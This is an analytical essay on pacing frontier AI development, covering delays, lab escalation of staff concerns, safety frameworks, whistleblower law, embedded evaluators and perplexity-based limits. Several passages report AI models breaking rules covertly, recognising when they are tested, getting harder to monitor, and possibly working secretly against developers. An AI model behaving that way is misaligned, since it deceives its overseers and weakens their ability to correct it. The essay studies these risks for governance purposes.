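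In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks a delay of a year or two is far too short. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, expects that making the risk very small would take many years. That is longer than America's lead over China, so he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Even if he is right about how long reducing the risk would take, a one-year delay could still be worthwhile, because the benefits of a delay can outweigh its drawbacks even if it doesn't solve alignment.

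Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones looks tiny by comparison. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's plan to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

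Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how fast safety research advances compared with capabilities, and nobody has a good measure of that. Researchers can follow capabilities through benchmark scores. But Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a better safety score may only mean that a model is more capable.

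Some safety work has been quick. In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research reported a training method that cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic's freeze on its training environments lasted about a month, and its new filter for Fable 5 took less than three weeks.

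These repairs fix particular faults, and a stronger model can undo them. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to monitor its models had weakened as they advanced. Bostrom's table assumes that the risk falls every year, but it may not fall if labs spend the year training more capable systems. Safety researchers most need time between one jump in capability and the next.

AI may also speed up safety research. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers this very important because human alignment researchers are few and slow. But he adds that even if AI does most of the work, the amount of time it has still matters. People will also need time to check the results, particularly if they don't fully trust the AI that produced them.

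### How a delay could be wasted

A lab could fail to use the time a delay gives it. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, other models soon took up most of the freed computing power. A pause of fixed length gives staff no particular reason to finish anything, so a lab would do better to name the tests a model must pass before work resumes. Bostrom's calculations support this. When he lets safety tests determine the launch date, the average wait grows by more than a year in some scenarios and shrinks by two years in another, but the expected outcome improves in all of them.

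Bostrom also worries that if a pause comes too early and nothing much happens, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Amodei thinks researchers can now learn from models that misbehave in revealing ways, which is one answer to this worry. Waiting for clearer danger is also risky if AI is already speeding up its own development, because there may be less time to react later.

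Another problem is stockpiled computing power, often called an overhang. If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during a pause, capabilities could leap forward when it ends. Suppose a lab's computing power doubles every year. After a six-week delay, it would start training with about 8% more than on the original date, but after two years it would have four times as much. The overhang is therefore a good objection to a long halt that ends without restrictions, but a weak one to a short delay. After a long pause, regulators could limit the size of the first training runs and raise the limit in steps. Slowing down without stopping would reduce the leap further and give people time to get used to each new model.

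A temporary pause could also become permanent. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may find a reason to wait a little longer, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A law that expires on a set date unless renewed could guard against that, though frightened legislators might keep renewing it. Enforcing a worldwide pause could also concentrate a dangerous amount of power, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries.

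The most serious objection to a delay is that less careful rivals will catch up. A lab can use its lead to work on safety, but Bostrom thinks the leading lab is only a few months ahead. A longer delay therefore requires rivals to slow down too, and many people assume they never would. Carlsmith thinks this assumption may be too pessimistic. In his invented example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a good reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is waiting, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you would probably rather wait too.

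Each country then needs confidence that the other will wait, which is easier to achieve than persuading the other to act against its own interests. But both governments have to believe the danger is real. A president who calls the danger a hoax would see little risk in rushing, whatever China did.

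## How unease becomes a decision inside a lab

Lab leaders who accept that some delays are worthwhile still have to decide when to order one. The first person to see the need is often a tester or an engineer without the authority to order a delay. They have to convince a manager, who has to convince an executive, and either may decide that the worry doesn't justify a delay. Many worries are false alarms, so that decision is often right. But a lab's safety rules matter most when its leaders would prefer to go ahead, so the test for any such rule is whether it still binds the company after a manager or executive has overruled the person who raised the worry.

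### Where a worry gets lost

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen in the cold and leak. NASA officials challenged their data. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, later testified that he couldn't quantify the danger and could only say that the cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, NASA launched, and all seven astronauts died. The investigating commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' objections.

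Boisjoly had good reasons for his fear but couldn't express it in the form his listeners wanted. Contractors normally had to show NASA that a launch was safe, but that evening the engineers had to show that this one was unsafe.

AI testers often notice that a model's manner has changed before they can say what is wrong with it. The GPT-4o testers could say only that the model felt slightly off, and the launch metrics were good. In a meeting, a metric is easier to argue from than a feeling, even if it measures the wrong thing, because everyone can compare it with last month's figure.

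A worry also weakens when many people share a decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government. So many officials contribute to a policy that each can truthfully say they did only a small part. Thompson thought each official should answer for what they contributed and what they could have known. He didn't want to blame only the person at the top, who may have known nothing, or the whole organisation, which excuses every member. By 2014 he was placing more emphasis on the responsibility of the people who design an organisation, since they can be at fault for a process in which warnings disappear.

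In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, different people at OpenAI saw different warning signs and nobody knew about all of them, which fits Thompson's description. By Thompson's later standard, much of the responsibility lies with whoever should have made sure those people shared what they knew.

Even careful people lose information as they pass it on. If a worry passes through four people, and each has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of passing it on intact, it reaches the top intact about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A direct line from the tester to the person who decides would avoid most of that loss.

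A fixed launch date makes it even harder to get more time for testing. Once customers and journalists expect a launch on Tuesday, whoever wants another week has to justify cancelling it, as OpenAI's testers would have had to do in 2024 after invitations to the launch party had gone out.

### Deciding in advance

Safety frameworks tie safeguards to test results in advance, and are meant to settle which safeguards are needed before a launch is planned. A tester can then say that a model may have crossed a threshold the company already set, which is more persuasive than saying that something feels wrong. If the company must also show that the model is below the threshold, uncertainty favours caution.

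Anthropic applied a rule of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and every earlier model had needed only the second level, ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The decision went roughly like this:

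1. Staff judged that Opus 4 was enough of an advance on earlier models to need a full assessment.
2. They tested its dangerous knowledge and skills. In one trial, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much.
3. They compared the result with limits from Anthropic's own risk model. The company had estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would add little risk, and that 5 or more would add a lot.
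4. They asked whether they could rule out that the model had reached the threshold, as they had for every earlier model. They concluded that they couldn't.
5. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, who held the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, had the final say. Anthropic applied ASL-3.

A ratio of 2.5 was on the safe side of the lower limit, but the trial was small. Each average had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). Under a rule that required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released the model with its old safeguards. Instead it added classifiers, which are smaller models that watch conversations and block help with such weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal.

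Uncertainty was enough to change what Anthropic did, though it hadn't been enough at NASA. But the case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have delayed a release, because it had prepared the new safeguards in advance and released Opus 4 on the day it announced them. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. A company that can rewrite a standard just before applying it is only partly bound by it. The policy also gave the testers no way to appeal to anyone outside the company if Amodei and Kaplan disagreed with them.

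### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

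If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, stricter rules at OpenAI protect the public less than before. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the conditions applied, probably while it was losing customers to that competitor.

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. The third version of that policy, adopted in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the strictest requirements in the second group. The company promises to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, but it describes the goals as public targets rather than firm commitments. It still says it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

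Kaplan told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors carried on. The company also argued that governments had been slow to act, that tests often didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone. These are fair points, and a modest promise that a company will keep is better than one it privately expects to break. But Chris Painter of METR warned in the same article that without clear thresholds, danger could build up slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm.

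In 2025, a worried Anthropic employee could say that the company's policy required a halt until the safeguards were ready. Under the 2026 version, they also have to persuade executives that Anthropic is in the lead, which depends on how capable competitors' secret models are. If OpenAI is allowed to relax its safeguards when a rival does, and Anthropic promises to wait only while it is ahead, one careless lab could weaken both companies' commitments.

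OpenAI has since added rules. Its spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements to Mills in November, probably those in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which came out six days before Mills's article. The document sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI says it isolates models during research, and tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools, after learning from the July break-in that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models.

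These safeguards cover the stage that frightens researchers most, but OpenAI's executives can relax them as easily as they adopted them.

### Taking a worry over the company's head

An employee who loses the argument can try an internal channel. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that staff concerns can influence a lab's decisions, because OpenAI gave those concerns as its reason. Beaumont notes that OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, so it also had a reason to look careful. OpenAI's leaders agreed with the researchers, so the delay doesn't show what happens when the two disagree.

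Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, sent the board a memo in 2023 saying that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. He says that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for the memo and cited it when firing him in April 2024. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

Two months later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried them were perfectly legal. They asked the companies to:

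- drop agreements that stop staff from criticising the company over risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests they did not feel safe giving their names. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment agreements could penalise staff for talking to regulators.

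California has since met part of the letter's request. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief directors every quarter, so a warning has fewer chances to get lost before it reaches them.

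The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A pretraining engineer such as Jacob Coxon might not qualify. Other staff can still use California's general whistleblower law, but only to report suspected lawbreaking.

Another provision of SB 53 may matter more. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation. An overruled tester can therefore report that the company has broken its own rules, and the executive who overruled them doesn't judge the complaint. This comes closer to passing the test than anything the labs have promised voluntarily. But a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it has a reason to promise less now that breaking a promise has legal consequences. The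 fine is also tiny for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

In the best-known attempt to use this provision, an outside watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of employees' reports in 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how often lab staff use the law.

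Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. If a company punishes them, it has to show that it had another reason. They may also go public if the authorities don't act in time or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but would struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

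None of these laws stops a training run while someone investigates. Most of the dissent the public heard in 2026 came through X and Axios rather than official channels.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their labs. An embedded evaluator has roughly the access of an employee and can see a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A researcher who has lost an argument could explain it to the evaluator, who doesn't answer to the same executives.

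The consulting firm Accenture was the first partner Anthropic announced, on 18 September. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has little interest in alarming them. The two companies can't yet rely on any common standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

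Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. METR joined Anthropic's work with independent evaluators in October, and six of its employees now have desks, equipment and access to internal tools at the company. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

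Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements as useful but considers them well short of employee-level access. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work.

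Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned by talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

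That condition protects OpenAI from rumours, but it weakens the arrangement in the cases where a worried person needs it most. An overruled researcher may have only a suspicion and a memory of a meeting. If they told Apollo, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

Evaluators can't stop a launch at either company, but they can make it embarrassing with a bad report. This gives them some influence as long as the company keeps working with them. If a lab ended the arrangement after a bad report, the evaluators and the public could do little except infer that the report was the reason.

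### The Accord and Amodei's five principles

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger from AI a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six AI companies. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, and promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

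The Accord creates no legally binding rules, Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A chief executive who ignored it would break a promise to the president, which could have unpleasant consequences, but an employee couldn't enforce it. It has still had some effect. OpenAI signed agreements with the four evaluators within seven weeks and presented them as a way of keeping its commitments under the Accord. The White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

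Amodei wants Congress to go further. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that a federal law should contain at least five elements:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess the dangers of their models. California already requires some of this.
- **Testing and auditing.** Companies would have to test their models and submit to audits.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to admit them, as Anthropic has done voluntarily.
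- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The law would keep AI from taking over the whole job of building its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would govern how fast the most advanced models improve.

The last two would limit a lab's pace directly. The others would mainly produce information, which someone would still have to act on. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a small step towards the speed limit.

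In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei also says that a company that complies with the law should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts the premise of Amodei's essay that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

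A statute would pass the test better than any company policy, because executives can't waive it. Its strength would depend on details that Amodei has only outlined and on the regulator, which may be short of staff or friendly with the industry. Its passage is also uncertain. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". But Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders want to pass an AI bill, though Trump could veto it.

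### A ceiling based on perplexity

A law or agreement that limits labs' pace needs something to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's scores on 22 November, even though they help competitors judge how far along the company is.

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. In an example from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model sees "I really like", and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", the word that actually comes next. The tester repeats this for every token in a text the model hasn't seen before and averages the results:

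log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

If a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the three terms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average would be 0.77. A lower average is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average.

OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 to below 0.8. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, also gives the score of an unnamed model. Converting the scores back into probabilities makes them easier to compare:

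| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects major new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The steps look small, but they separate GPT-3.5, a chatbot, from OpenAI's newest models, which solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next range, and says labs may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models in that range to be harder to monitor and better at noticing tests. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he also worries AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and so advance faster than safety work.

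He therefore wants labs to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a similar series of thresholds, and the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model.

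Perplexity is attractive as a limit because a lab can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do, whether people or AI did the research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling it a natural metric to track. The score also stays the same under pressure from colleagues, whereas most worried testers can be talked out of their position in a meeting.

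However, labs can't compare their scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If one lab treats a word as a single token with a score of 1, and another splits it into two tokens whose scores add up to 1, the second lab's average is only 0.5, although both models predicted the word equally well. Measuring the score per character would fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that such adjustments are easy. The choice of text also matters, and OpenAI used a fairly small amount of computer code.

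A lab could also cheat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, yet it could be extremely capable. An evaluator would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

The larger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, so it does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's score barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models learned to reason at length in that time. A ceiling set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

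Ivanov tried to measure how much progress such a ceiling would miss. He fitted a line to 19 reasoning models with public weights, predicting each model's score on a broad capabilities index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3-point yearly gain for the best open models overall. A perplexity ceiling would therefore cut the speed of progress by half at most. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading labs, which might put far more effort into later training if a ceiling stopped them from lowering perplexity. Halving the speed could still be worthwhile, particularly if safety research kept its present pace.

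The ceiling does not bind anyone yet. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki gives neither a first limit nor a starting date. Anthropic prefers to base limits on tests of what models can do, but Don't Worry About the Vase criticizes the company for not naming a specific measure either.

If the labs agreed on a numerical limit and let outsiders check it, an executive who overruled a worried tester would still have to stop at that limit. Someone would then have to decide when monitoring had improved enough for the lab to resume, and Zach Stein-Perlman argues in a reply to Davidmanheim that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Unless the agreement gave the decision to resume to someone outside the lab, the executive could overrule the tester again.
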